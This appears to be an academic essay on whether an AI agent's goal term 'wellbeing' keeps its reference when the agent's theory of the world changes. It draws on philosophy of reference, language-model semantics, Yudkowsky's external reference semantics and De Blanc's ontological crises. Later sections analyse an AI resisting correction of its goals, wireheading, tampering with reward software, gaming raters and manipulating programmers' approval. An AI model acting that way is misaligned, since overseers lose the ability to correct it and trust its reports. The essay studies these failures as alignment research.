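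Wellbeing splits into affect, which is how people feel from moment to moment, and life evaluation. Suppose a plan raises people's average affect from 6 to 7 out of 10 and lowers their average life evaluation from 7 to 6. If the causal history of the word "wellbeing" connects it equally to both, the word partially denotes each, and the agent's goal does not determine whether the plan is an improvement. Bishop could say that the word refers to a network that includes both, but he would still need to know how the plan affects the network's strength. On a descriptivist theory, the answer depends on how much weight people give to their different beliefs about wellbeing. A role-based theorist has to ask which one, or which combination, people have reason to want for one another.

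**The self or conscious experience turns out not to exist as conceived.** Derek Parfit argued that a person is nothing more than a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. Illusionists about consciousness deny that experiences have the private, indescribable qualities they seem to have. On the causal theory, people who said they felt well were still responding to something, so they may have referred to a real condition and misunderstood its nature. If the illusionists are right, a descriptivist who gives enough weight to those private qualities would have to say that "wellbeing" refers to nothing. Bishop allows that wellbeing might be a failed posit "like caloric or aether", though his conditions about what people value would survive illusionism.

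The role-based theory can't settle whether "wellbeing" keeps its referent without an account of why suffering matters. If suffering matters only because of a private quality that nothing has, "wellbeing" may refer to nothing. But someone who became an illusionist would still pull their hand off a hot stove, and would still have reason to pull a child's hand off it.

**People extend the term to very different beings.** Researchers already apply "wellbeing" to infants and even to countries. An octopus is a harder case, because it may have pleasant states but has no culture to value anything and probably no long-term plans. It may therefore have some of the candidate properties that occur together in Felicity, but not all of them. Whether it can have wellbeing in the same sense depends on which of those properties the word referred to, and people never had to settle this when they applied the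 word only to other people. The descriptivist theory counts the octopus if it fits enough of the description. The role-based theory counts it if we can want things for its sake, which seems to be the right question but may be just as hard to answer.

| Ontology change | Causal theory | Descriptivist theory | Role-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings are neural states | Survives, unless the word referred to a neural kind that turns out to be several | Survives, because the states still feel pleasant | Survives, because people have the same reasons to want relief |
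| Affect and life evaluation diverge | Indeterminate if both explain the samples equally well, but the same candidates remain | Depends on which beliefs matter most | Survives if there is a fact about what people have reason to want |
| No self or experience as conceived | Probably survives, because something caused people's reports | Likely to fail if the felt quality is essential | Disputed, because the reasons may depend on what the new theory denies |
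| Extension to unfamiliar beings | Unclear at first, and new groundings may cause a switch | Survives for people, and covers other beings if they fit well enough | Survives, and covers any being we can want things for |

Extending the term "wellbeing" to unfamiliar beings threatens preservation most. The loss of conscious experience probably leaves the referent in place under the causal theory, which the preservation argument relies on, even though this change looks more alarming. The split between affect and life evaluation is a serious problem for P3, but the candidates stay the same, so the split may make the target unclear without changing it.

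Extending the term to new things adds groundings in them, which can change what it refers to. There are several times as many chickens as people. If an agent monitored all the chickens and reported on their "wellbeing", most applications of the word would soon be to chickens. On Devitt's theory, this might switch the word's reference to something that chickens and people share, perhaps a pleasant brain state. The agent could then count a plan as a success even if it left people content but without friends or projects. A hedonist might reply that the word referred to pleasant states all along, and the word's earlier history does not decisively refute this.

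Contextualism offers some protection, because "wellbeing" could have a new sense when applied to chickens while its human sense stays the same. But the agent would then have two targets, and its original goal would not specify how much of one to give up for the other.

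## Terms in artificial systems

An agent's reports about chickens could change what "wellbeing" refers to only if the agent were using the human word. P5 is the claim that the agent is using that word. For this to be true, something has to link the agent's goal term to the people who used the word before. The same spelling isn't enough, since a programmer could give the name "wellbeing" to a variable that stores room temperatures.

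Among people, the link requires the learner to intend to use the word as their source does. Present systems probably lack such intentions. A defender of P5 therefore has to explain how a machine could inherit a word's reference without one, or how its training could ground the word anew.

### Grounding by training

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) begins with an imaginary woman called Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down without anyone assessing her. Lucie wants to know what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness.

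A neural network consists of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths change during training. The bank can show Lucie all of SmartCredit's roughly 150,000 connections, and the list of about 100,000 numbers that represents her finances and social media activity. But with other training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's politics or favourite films. It became a credit scorer because programmers ran it on millions of old cases, compared its results with human assessors' scores, and had it adjust its connections to reduce the difference. Cappelen and Dever therefore look at the network's history to find out what the output 550 is about.

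Kripke's account doesn't fit that history as it stands. SmartCredit never points at anything, never introduces a term by description and never intends to follow anyone's usage. Cappelen and Dever think these are just the human ways of doing something more general. They propose to remove from Kripke's theory whatever is peculiar to human minds and keep the structure, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. Their version of grounding, which they call anchoring, is roughly this:

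SmartCredit's output refers to being high risk because programmers labelled the training cases "high risk" or "low risk" and scored the network well when its output matched the labels.

Scoring thus fixes what the network's terms refer to, as pointing at samples does for people's terms. For names, they adapt Evans's idea of a dominant source. SmartCredit can refer to Lucie if she is the main source of the information it receives about an applicant, even if much of it is false.

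The proposal leaves a lot open, as its proponents admit. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels thousands of past borrowers and mistakenly marks three people who repaid their loans, A, B and C, as "high risk". The borrowers with that label are then not all high risk, but they do all share the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. If anchoring picks the property that the labelled cases share, SmartCredit's output refers to this combined property. If it picks the property Pat meant to mark, the output refers to being high risk. That is surely the better answer, but it makes reference depend partly on a human intention.

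Even the scoring formula can matter. If a borrower really is high risk and the network gives this a probability of *p*, the penalty with two categories is 2(1 − *p*)² under the Brier score and −log₁₀ *p* under log loss.

| Probability given to the truth | Brier penalty | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.960 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996 | 3 |

The lower probability raises the Brier penalty by less than 2% and the log-loss penalty by 50%, so training on log-loss does more to discourage confident mistakes. If the network makes many confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators, then on one version of anchoring, log-loss training could tie its output to being either high risk or a bitcoin speculator, while Brier training would tie it to being high risk.

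Cappelen and Dever choose between such versions by adapting a principle from Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and says "She is F, G and H", which is false of Bea but happens to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. Taking "she" to refer to the stranger would give Alex more true beliefs but no knowledge, because he has no contact with her. If "she" refers to Bea, he at least knows that she is in front of him. Williamson concludes that the right theory of reference maximises the speaker's knowledge. For machines, Cappelen and Dever want the theory that maximises the knowledge of the people who interpret the outputs. Their reason is that people want machines as a source of knowledge.

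This is awkward for the preservation argument, because what people can learn from an output depends on what they care about. Cappelen and Dever accept that a change in users' interests could change what a system's stored information refers to, even if the information itself stays the same. On their theory, then, a machine's term could have a good history that still doesn't fix its referent.

The principle may also be too generous to a system that has drifted. If the wellbeing agent has come to track survey scores, its users might learn most by treating its reports as reports about scores. The reports would then be accurate, but its designers would want to say it was wrong about wellbeing.

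### When a program changes after training

Transmission between machines differs from anything that happens between people. Cappelen and Dever discuss four cases in an appendix.

In one thought experiment, programmers in Oslo train a network on photographs of ducks and email a copy to Austin. The copy has no training history of its own, but it contains everything the Oslo network learned, so it is hard to see what more it would need for its outputs to be about ducks too.

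It is less clear what a network's output refers to when it is based on a description. Suppose programmers have a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and want one that recognises eiders. Another program adjusts the old network's connections using a description of an eider's colouring. The new network usually identifies eiders correctly, though no eider or photograph of one played any part in its training. Perhaps the description grounds the output's reference to eiders, as a description grounded the reference of "Neptune". Or perhaps the output still refers to black ducks and the network is almost always wrong, which is much harder to believe.

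A third program, Lockdown, indicates whether it is safe to go outdoors. It outputs "safe" in Oslo and "unsafe" in Stockholm, and these don't conflict because each is about the place where the program is running. A theory of reference for machines has to explain what makes an output depend on context in this way. The same question arises for "wellbeing" if Alexandrova is right that nurses and urban planners use the word for different things.

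The remaining case is the closest to an ontology change. Programmers train a network to detect cancer, then let it look for new patterns and revise its own categories. After a while it disagrees with many of the labels in its original training set. This could have happened in three ways:

- The labels contained mistakes, and the network is now better at detecting cancer than the doctors who wrote them.
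- "Cancer" is a confused category, and the network has found a medically sounder one that groups diseases differently.
- The network has gone wrong and is tracking some medically useless feature of people's blood.

Cappelen and Dever ask whether the outputs are still about cancer in each case, and say that no simple application of Kripke's picture will answer this question. They find it plausible that many such questions have no predetermined answer, and that the correct answer will depend on how people decide to treat these machines as they get more used to them.

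With its new science, the wellbeing agent could have learned more about W, switched to a better-unified property near W, or ended up using "wellbeing" for something nobody cares about. Deferring to later decisions is reasonable when the aim is to interpret a machine, and it resembles Michaelson's view that later use can decide what an earlier utterance referred to. But the agent's designers want to know now whether it still has its old target. If there is no answer until people decide, then P5 isn't yet true of the agent, even if its training began with human labels.

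### Contents and rules unlike ours

The discussion so far assumes that machines refer to the same kinds of things people do, and by broadly similar rules. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that neither assumption need be true.

Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor might be a parasite, which people could easily name. But it might fall under no human category, and people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for. In that case, the system's output would have what Cappelen and Dever call alien content.

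A system's rules of reference could also be alien. Cappelen and Dever point out that the causal theory is true of human names partly because we defer to experts and judge that a name belongs to the person at the start of the causal chain. If speakers ignored a name's history, the causal theory would be false of their language. An AI system's words could look like English but get their content in some other way, for instance from how a web archive selected and stored the text in the system's training data.

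Cappelen and Dever recognise that there must be limits to this. Someone might claim that his pet rock says it is snowing, because for rocks a cluster of quartz crystals in the upper left means snow. To rule out such claims, they require an explanation of how the proposed facts could give something the role contents have, such as helping to assess actions. The crystals can't meet this requirement, but a system that helps to manage an economy might, if its inner states help explain how well it does so.

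The lesson for P5 is that similar behaviour doesn't establish a shared history or shared rules. Cappelen and Dever add that different kinds of words in one language could get their content in different ways, and mention moral vocabulary as a possible example. If so, proving that "Paris" refers when a machine uses it would show little about "wellbeing".

They come closest to value terms when they discuss the rule that no AI system may injure a human being or let one come to harm. A system without the concepts of injury and harm can't follow this rule as we understand it. They suggest finding the system's nearest concept and checking whether facts related to human flourishing determine its content. This is a sensible start, but the check is too weak for the wellbeing agent, because survey scores are also related to human flourishing and a concept of high scores might pass.

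### Whether language models inherit reference

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are more closely connected to human words than SmartCredit is. They learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, nearly all of which people wrote to talk about the world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that a language model could learn what words mean. They imagine a superintelligent octopus that picks up English by eavesdropping on people on land. It learns to use "coconut" just as they do, but it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. A causal theorist can reply that people refer to plenty of things they have never encountered and couldn't recognise.

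Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen developed this reply in 2024. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* recounts their argument that a model's input consists of strings with histories that connect them to their referents, not just bare strings of symbols. In their example, Luke has read only one claim about Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete, yet Luke refers to Peano when he repeats it. If a word's history gives it a referent when Luke uses it, even though he has no true beliefs about Peano, it might do the same when a model uses a word. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the intentions that Kripke required.

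In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a language model can use names to refer without having intentions. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states. People use most names automatically, without forming an intention each time to use the name as their source did, so he thinks later uses require only that the speaker not intend to deviate. When someone first picks up a name, something must also ensure that their later uses continue their source's use of it. An intention does this in people, and the design does it in a language model, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them. Koch concludes that names in a model's output have the same referents as in those texts.

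He thinks the conclusion also holds on Evans's and Devitt's theories, if statistics about which words occur near a name can count as the model's information about the name's bearer. Those statistics come from texts by people who got their information, directly or through others, from the bearer.

Ostertag objects to the idea that a word's history is enough to ground its reference. A good explanation of why "water" refers to H2O has to cite something that H2O has and its rivals lack. History distinguishes H2O from XYZ, which has never been on Earth, but not from oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone has named also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers whether speakers might defer to chemists, who use the word for pure samples of H2O and not for pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of tap water, and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on the experiment. Explaining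 which of their uses other speakers defer to would require the beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was supposed to avoid.

This is the qua problem again, and it is as serious for human words as for a model's. Ostertag rejects Mandelkern and Linzen's premise that history alone grounds reference, and the trouble with "jade" and "mass" suggests that he is right. His objection does less damage to Koch, who only needs the model's word to refer to whatever the human word refers to. The model can inherit that reference regardless of what makes the human word refer to H2O and not oxygen.

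Koch and Ostertag do disagree about inheritance itself. Ostertag reads Kripke as saying that the intention to preserve reference is essential to fixing a name's referent, while Koch thinks a suitable design can replace that intention. Ostertag allows that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had such intentions, or if deference turned out not to be essential, but he doubts both conditions. Koch seems to have the better argument, at least for names, because Kripke introduced the requirement to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, and a system designed to prevent such cases achieves the same purpose.

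### Whose intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject inherited reference on a different ground. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to, even though the context favours the other. They extend the argument to all words, because people could interpret any string of sounds or marks in endless ways,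 and someone's intention has to settle which convention applies. For example, a speaker who says "There is something in the boot" might be using Canadian English or British English.

They accept one exception, which they consider rare. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, that speaker's intention determines what she has reported.

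The cricket bat example shows that a speaker's intention can override context, but context may still help settle what a word refers to when nobody has an intention. A model that writes "boot" in a paragraph about cars is continuing the usage of the British texts it learned from, and Koch could say that this is enough to fix the word's reference. Names like "Paris" and words like "water" usually have one dominant use for the model to continue.

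The objection is stronger for "wellbeing". When Masha's friend and the social worker asked how she was doing, their purposes determined what they were asking about. If a model outputs that Masha is doing well and the surrounding text fits both senses, the model has no purpose that would determine which sense applies. The reference of its word may then be indeterminate, even if the word inherited everything that human usage can contribute.

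Alternatively, the designers' intentions might supply the meaning. Cappelen and Dever mention this as an option for people who follow Paul Grice in explaining meaning by speakers' communicative intentions. Its defenders agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that meaning requires intentions, but deny that they must be the system's own. The designers can't have an intention about each sentence a chatbot writes, since they couldn't predict most of them, but they can have a general intention for it to use English words as English speakers do, and perhaps a more specific one about the word "wellbeing" in the agent's instructions.

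This view allows for error, as Pat's mislabelled borrowers showed. If the designers meant overall human wellbeing, an agent that reports survey scores is making a mistake. But the designers may intend the agent's goal term to refer to W and still build a system in which nothing depends on W. Knowing what the term was supposed to refer to wouldn't then establish that the agent has a term that refers to it.

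Koch extends his argument beyond names to what he calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever stands in the right relation to actual samples. These include "gold", "tiger" and social terms such as "money". People who use "wellbeing" for whatever Felicity and others like her have in common are treating it as a paradigm term. If the human word works that way, a model can inherit its reference. If a word's role in guiding choices fixes its reference, as Wedgwood thinks it does for "wrong", then learning from texts isn't enough, because "wellbeing" must also have that role in the system. Koch's argument therefore can't establish P5 for value terms without an independent case for P4.

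### Retraining as a source of switches

Koch grants that designers could train an AI system to deviate from human language use. He thinks they don't, because the first stage of training teaches a model to predict human text. But in a later stage, people rate the model's answers and the model is adjusted to get better ratings, so it is no longer designed only to use words as those texts do.

Cappelen and Dever describe how a change of feedback could change what a program's outputs are about. A bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. Because some mistakes cost more than others, the programmers later start scoring the program by how much money its verdicts lose. It begins to approve some small loans that people fail to repay. The program is now making more mistakes than before if its "yes" still means "safe from default", but not if "yes" has come to mean "safe from costly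 default". Finally, the programmers use the bank's overall financial health as feedback. Profits rise, but nobody can now say what the program looks for in an application.

The same thing could happen to "wellbeing". What follows applies Evans's and Devitt's theories to retraining, which neither of them discussed.

Ratings connect the word "wellbeing" with the quality of answers. A person who rates a paragraph about a patient's wellbeing usually hasn't met the patient. If raters prefer warm and confident answers, the model learns to write "her wellbeing has improved" where the phrase will please them. One round of this looks like an occasional misapplication, which on Devitt's theory does not change the referent, but many rounds form a pattern, which can change it.

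Survey scores are closer to W, which helps to cause them, so training on scores could add groundings in W. But whenever the model encounters a high level of W through a survey, it also encounters a high score, so this material alone doesn't determine whether the word refers to W or to the score.

Machine-written text adds no groundings on Devitt's theory, but on Evans's it adds information, and its errors can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraction *h* of each new model's training text comes from people, and all the information in that part comes from W. The rest comes from the previous model, which repeats what it learned but shifts a tenth of its remaining W-based information to survey scores. If *b* is the share of information that comes from scores, the next model's share is

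*b*′ = (1 − *h*)(*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

Starting from *b* = 0, the share rises towards a limit that depends on *h*.

| Share of text from people | Long-run share of information from scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 66% |
| none | 100% |

If the dominant source is the one that supplies more than half the information, scores become dominant only when people write less than about 9% of the text. If people write 5%, this happens in the tenth model. The error rate is the same in every row, so the rows differ because of the steady supply of human usage. That supply offers less protection if people have started to copy how the agent uses the word.

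### Evidence of a switch

If the agent came to disagree with people more about who is doing well, that would not show that its word had switched reference. An agent that had learned more about W would also disagree with them, like the network that became better than the doctors at detecting cancer.

Cases where W and the scores do not match are more informative. Suppose a translation error in a hospital's questionnaire leads patients on one ward to circle 9 when they feel terrible. The agent reports that they are doing well, and then somebody tells it about the error. If it withdraws the report, it was treating the scores as evidence of something else, much as the older villagers would have stopped calling the hermit "Turnip". If it accepts that the patients feel terrible but still says that their wellbeing is high because the scores are high, that is evidence that its word now refers to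 scores.

A single apology proves little, because a language model may have learned that people usually back down when someone corrects them. The evidence would be stronger if the correction changed how the agent applied the word to new patients, including on wards where nobody had mentioned an error.

Training records can also show whether any feedback would have corrected the agent when the scores were high but people's lives were going badly. If none would have, Boyd's condition for reference to W is no longer met, because nothing tends to make what the agent says true of W. Engineers could also take two copies of the agent, continue training only one on scores, and compare how the copies use the word. This would show what the extra training had changed, but not whether the change was an error about W or a switch in reference.

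It also matters whose word has switched reference. If doctors and patients keep correcting the agent by pointing to how people's lives are going, "wellbeing" still refers to W in their language. The agent may be misusing a word of that language, or it may have started its own practice of using the word.

### Words and the states that guide action

All of this concerns a word that the agent writes, but the agent's goal may depend on an internal state instead. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Lucie points to a unit in the middle of SmartCredit whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her. The bank tells her that it means nothing by itself. Cappelen and Dever restrict their theory to outputs and leave the content of such internal states for later work.

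Koch's argument doesn't cover these internal states either. It applies to words because people used the same words in the training texts, and the model continues their use. The internal states have no earlier users to inherit a reference from, so if they refer to anything, training or something else about the system must have grounded them.

How much this matters depends on how the agent works. One agent might read the instruction "promote human wellbeing", write down how each plan would affect people's wellbeing, and choose the plan whose described effects are best. Its goal term is then the word "wellbeing", and if Koch is right about value terms as well as names, P5 could be true of this agent. Another agent might learn through reward to assign each plan an internal value and choose the plan with the highest value. Its goal term is the state that carries this value, and the word "wellbeing"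 might appear only in its reports. The word could then refer to W while the state refers to predicted survey scores, or to nothing.

Designers may train an agent to promote wellbeing, but Cappelen and Dever give a reason to doubt that this makes its internal state refer to wellbeing. Suppose a bank asks a human adviser to find rules for approving loans that will improve its finances. He studies old cases and then makes excellent decisions. When the bank asks what he looks for, he says he looks for loans that will improve its finances. This answer is unsatisfactory because he must be looking for some feature of the applications, and the bank's finances are only his reason for looking for it. In the same way, the designers' aim may explain why the agent's internal state tracks a certain property without being that property.

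The designers could connect the word and the state, for example by training the state on plans that people had labelled according to their effect on "wellbeing". The human word would then be part of the state's history. But people would label each plan by looking at a description of it, so the state might be anchored to what people approve of in descriptions. The state would also have its own qua problem, which the word's long history would not solve.

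Plans that raise scores but leave people worse off would help show whether the agent's internal state tracks W or scores. Suppose the agent writes that such a plan would reduce people's wellbeing, but ranks it first anyway. Its word "wellbeing" still seems to refer correctly. The ranking is evidence that the state tracks scores, though the agent might also represent W correctly and fail to act on it. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the state directly and see which rankings changed. Interviewing the agent would not be enough, because the words in its answers could have kept their human referents whatever the state had come to track.

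## Goals defined by their referent

According to P6, an agent whose goal term keeps its referent continues to pursue that referent. But even if the wellbeing agent's term still refers to W after it adopts the new science, we can't yet infer which plans it will choose. It evaluates plans using a model that represents W only as the agent currently understands it.

In a variant of Twin Earth, people on a distant planet use the word "wellbeing" for a different property, V, and build an agent with exactly the same software as ours. The two agents' goal terms have different histories, so on a causal theory our agent's term refers to W and theirs refers to V. But the agents output the same plans as long as they receive the same inputs, so the difference in reference affects what they do only if W and V produce different inputs and the software responds to the difference.

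P6 could still be true of an agent built to treat its model of W as a fallible estimate, look for evidence about W, and change its plans when the evidence changes. P6 is therefore a requirement on the agent's design, which engineers may fail to meet.

### External reference semantics

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) made the first detailed attempt at such a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wanted an AI whose actions benefit people, a property he called Friendliness, and he expected programmers to describe Friendliness wrongly at first. An AI that treats their description as correct by definition has a reason to resist when they try to fix it. For example, if a programmer wants to delete one of its three goals, the AI predicts that its future self will work towards only two of its present goals, so it tries to prevent the deletion.

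Means to an end don't cause this trouble. Someone who carries an umbrella to stay dry has no reason to keep carrying it after learning that it leaks. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should hold its final goals in the same spirit, as hypotheses about something outside itself, and he called this external reference semantics. He contrasted three ways for an AI to represent what it is trying to achieve. Applied to the wellbeing agent, they are:

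1. The agent tries to achieve whatever its memory stores under the label "wellbeing".
2. The agent tries to achieve pleasant feelings, or whatever else its current description lists.
3. The agent tries to achieve an external thing that its current description describes approximately.

The first agent can replace the description stored in its memory with "a full battery" and then satisfy its goal by charging itself. Yudkowsky calls this wireheading, because an indicator of success has replaced success itself. The second agent has no motive to do this, since changing its memory to "full battery" would not add any pleasant feelings to the future. But it is too stable, because it will defend its description against the programmers' corrections as firmly as against its own tampering. The third agent also gains nothing by editing the description, but it can accept a correction as information about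 what it was already pursuing.

The second agent's goal is its descriptive content, while P6 might be true of the third. Yet the third agent has no special access to W. Yudkowsky points out that all of an AI's thoughts are internal, so when the third agent checks a plan against W, it checks the plan against its current description of W, as the second agent does. The two behave differently only when the description is in question. The third agent then discounts its conclusions, asks people, and lets them correct it.

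He also saw that a programmer could easily build a fake version. Suppose an AI stores "pleasant feelings: 0.9" and lowers the number whenever a programmer frowns. Calling the number a probability does not make it one, because it could equally be the strength of one of several goals, which frowns adjust. The AI's real goal would probably turn out to be avoiding frowns. So his design describes how an agent aiming at W should behave, but something else has to make the agent's 0.9 a probability about W.

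### Approval as evidence

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI believes its programmers know what Friendliness is, so it treats what they type as evidence about it. He works through an example with 100,000 possible situations in which the AI is considering some action.

| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
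| The action is not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Before the programmer comments, the AI is 90% confident that the action is Friendly. If he approves, the probability rises to 72,000 ÷ 72,100, or 99.86%. If he objects, it falls to 9 ÷ 9,009, or 0.1%. If he says nothing, it rises to about 95%, because he is more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

A single approval makes the AI almost certain that an action is good, but only because the programmer approves just 1% of bad actions. If he approved half of them, his approval would raise the AI's confidence from 90% to 93.5%. If he approved 80% of them, the same share as of good actions, its confidence would stay at 90%. An AI that has learned to make its proposals sound attractive pushes its programmer towards approving bad actions as often as good ones. It should then give his approval less weight, which it can do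 only if it models its own influence on him.

The AI also believes that its programmers are reliable partly because they told it so. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular but replies that the belief does no harm as long as it is true. A false belief of this kind could seem just as secure to the AI, at least until it has independent ways to check.

His other calculation concerns plans. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, he concludes that the plan has an 81% chance of fitting the referent. The full probability has two parts:

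P(plan fits W) = P(description is right and plan fits it) + P(description is wrong and plan fits W anyway).

The first part, his 81%, comes from multiplying 0.9 by 0.9, which is valid only if the two uncertainties are independent. They may not be. If the same brain science supports both the description and the prediction about the plan, a mistake in that science could make both wrong. Without independence, the first part can be anything from 80% to 90%.

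The calculation leaves out the second part. A plan that relieves severe pain may promote W even if W is not pleasant feeling. If the plan has a 50% chance of promoting W when the description is wrong, this adds 5 percentage points and brings the total to 86%. With no assumption about either part, the total could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

These corrections make the plan look better, but the problem gets worse when the agent chooses among many plans. Suppose the agent compares 10,000 plans and the description is wrong about 1,000 of them. One of those 1,000 can get an extremely high score because of the error. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, so the description could be right about most plans and wrong about the chosen one.

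The design does give the agent a reason to ask. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that cannot tell whether Friendliness is X or Y has a 50% chance of acting on the right one without asking and a 90% chance if it asks. He illustrates this with a dialogue in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the AI willingly accepts the programmer's correction, but only after it has transformed the Midwest. A better version reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm, and checks first.

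### Which link the goal aims at

Wellbeing usually affects training through several intermediate steps. A patient's wellbeing affects her behaviour and her report of how she is. A rater reads the report and scores the agent's work, and software turns the score into a reward that adjusts the agent. The agent's goal could refer to any link in this causal chain.

| Link the goal aims at | What else the agent would count as success |
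|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Nothing |
| Behaviour | Patients who smile while feeling terrible |
| Report | Patients who have learned to say they are fine |
| Rating | A false report that pleases the rater |
| Reward | Tampering with the software that records ratings |

The training history does not single out one link, because every training case contains all of them. This is the qua problem in another setting. The training data may even favour the wrong link. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 cases and the raters misjudge 20 of them. An agent that aims at high ratings gets full reward every time, while an agent that aims at W loses some reward on those 20. If the raters make no mistakes, the two do equally well. So the rewards alone never favour W over ratings. If the agent ends up aiming at W, there must be another reason, such as that the network already had a concept of wellbeing from human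 text that was easier to use.

More examples of human behaviour would help only up to a point. De Font-Reaulx observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show in their actions, so an AI that learns from behaviour has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He calls this the value generalization problem.

One could avoid ontological crises by giving an agent goals that concern only its own inputs, the last link in the causal chain. De Blanc considers agents of this kind, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximizes the numbers on a reward channel. An agent's inputs stay the same when it replaces its theory of the world, so such a goal survives every ontology change. De Blanc rejects the idea because builders care about the outside world, and the reward is only a proxy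 for it. This is a problem for anyone who treats a goal's survival as success, since the goal that survives most easily is one that nobody wanted the agent to have.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc wanted a systematic way to carry a goal about the outside world from an old model to a new one. His models have finitely many states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state.

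In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, gives square 4 a value of 1 and every other square 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function isn't defined for any of the five squares in its new model.

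The procedure looks for a translation, φ, that matches each new state with one or more old states and gives a probability for each match. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its matches. To choose φ, the procedure also looks for a translation in the other direction, written φ⁻¹, and makes the following total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the two models exchanged.

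Here *T*ˣ is the table of movements for action *x*, *A* is the table of observations, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. A small total means each model can replace the other and predict nearly the same movements and observations.

De Blanc's program started from random guesses and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave these matches:

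| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The translation gives the right result for an agent that moves right from new square 4. That square translates to old square 3, moving right leads to old square 4, and old square 4 translates back to new square 5. The match is worse for an agent that moves right from new square 2. The same procedure puts it in new square 4 with a probability of 72%, and in new square 3, the right answer, with a probability of only 28%. No translation could be perfect, because four old squares have to represent five new ones.

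The agent's goal is preserved, since it still wants to stand at the right end. If it had wanted to stand in old square 3, its goal would have been preserved less exactly, because new square 4 would now have a value of 1 and new square 3 a value of about 0.5.

This procedure may not preserve the referent. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so neither the names of the states nor the history of the agent's goal matters. In the Twin Earth case, a model of lakes of H2O and a model of lakes of XYZ would have exactly the same structure, given the tests available in 1750. The procedure could translate one into the other without any loss, although a causal theorist would say that the goal had changed from H2O to XYZ.

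Matching structure is a reasonable guide to a shared referent in ordinary cases, where an agent stays in the same place with the same sensors, but it can still mislead. In the hospital ward with the mistranslated questionnaire, suppose the agent's old model has two states, "well", in which patients circle 9, and "unwell", in which they circle 2. The agent then learns of a third state, in which patients circle 9 but feel terrible. If its actions affect this state in the same way as "well", the procedure will match the two, because both produce a 9. The translated goal will then count these patients as a success, even though the agent has learned that they feel terrible.

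Pärnpuu's variation on the corridor raises a different problem. He imagines a grid with four squares in each row and an agent in the second row that can move only left and right. The agent can reach the right-hand side. But if the top row turns out to have a fifth square, the agent cannot reach the grid's rightmost square, and it is unclear whether "the right end" meant that square or the end of the agent's own row. This distinction was unnecessary when every row appeared to have four squares.

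### Diamonds, pain and witches

Pärnpuu argues that ontology change raises several problems, some harder than others. In the easiest, a bridge law connects a term of the old theory with a term of the new one. Suppose the diamond machine, whose goal is defined in terms of carbon atoms, learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. It can translate "carbon atom" as "atom with six protons in its nucleus" and keep pursuing its goal.

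Even this translation involves a choice. Some carbon atoms have six neutrons and some have seven, a distinction the old model did not make. Chemists call both kinds carbon, and either can form diamond. A machine that counted only atoms with six neutrons would satisfy one possible reading of its old goal but reject real diamonds. To avoid this, it would need to know how people use the word "carbon".

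Bridge laws fail when the same higher-level condition can arise from several lower-level ones, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Two people who burn their hands are both in pain, though the activity in their brains may differ. Different combinations of genes can likewise produce blue eyes. Pärnpuu says an agent that knew of only one combination would not realise it had a problem. Similarly, a wellbeing agent that has discovered only one neural process that brings relief might count people who get relief through another as still suffering. It could look at their behaviour instead, but behaviour is a different link in the chain from the neural process.

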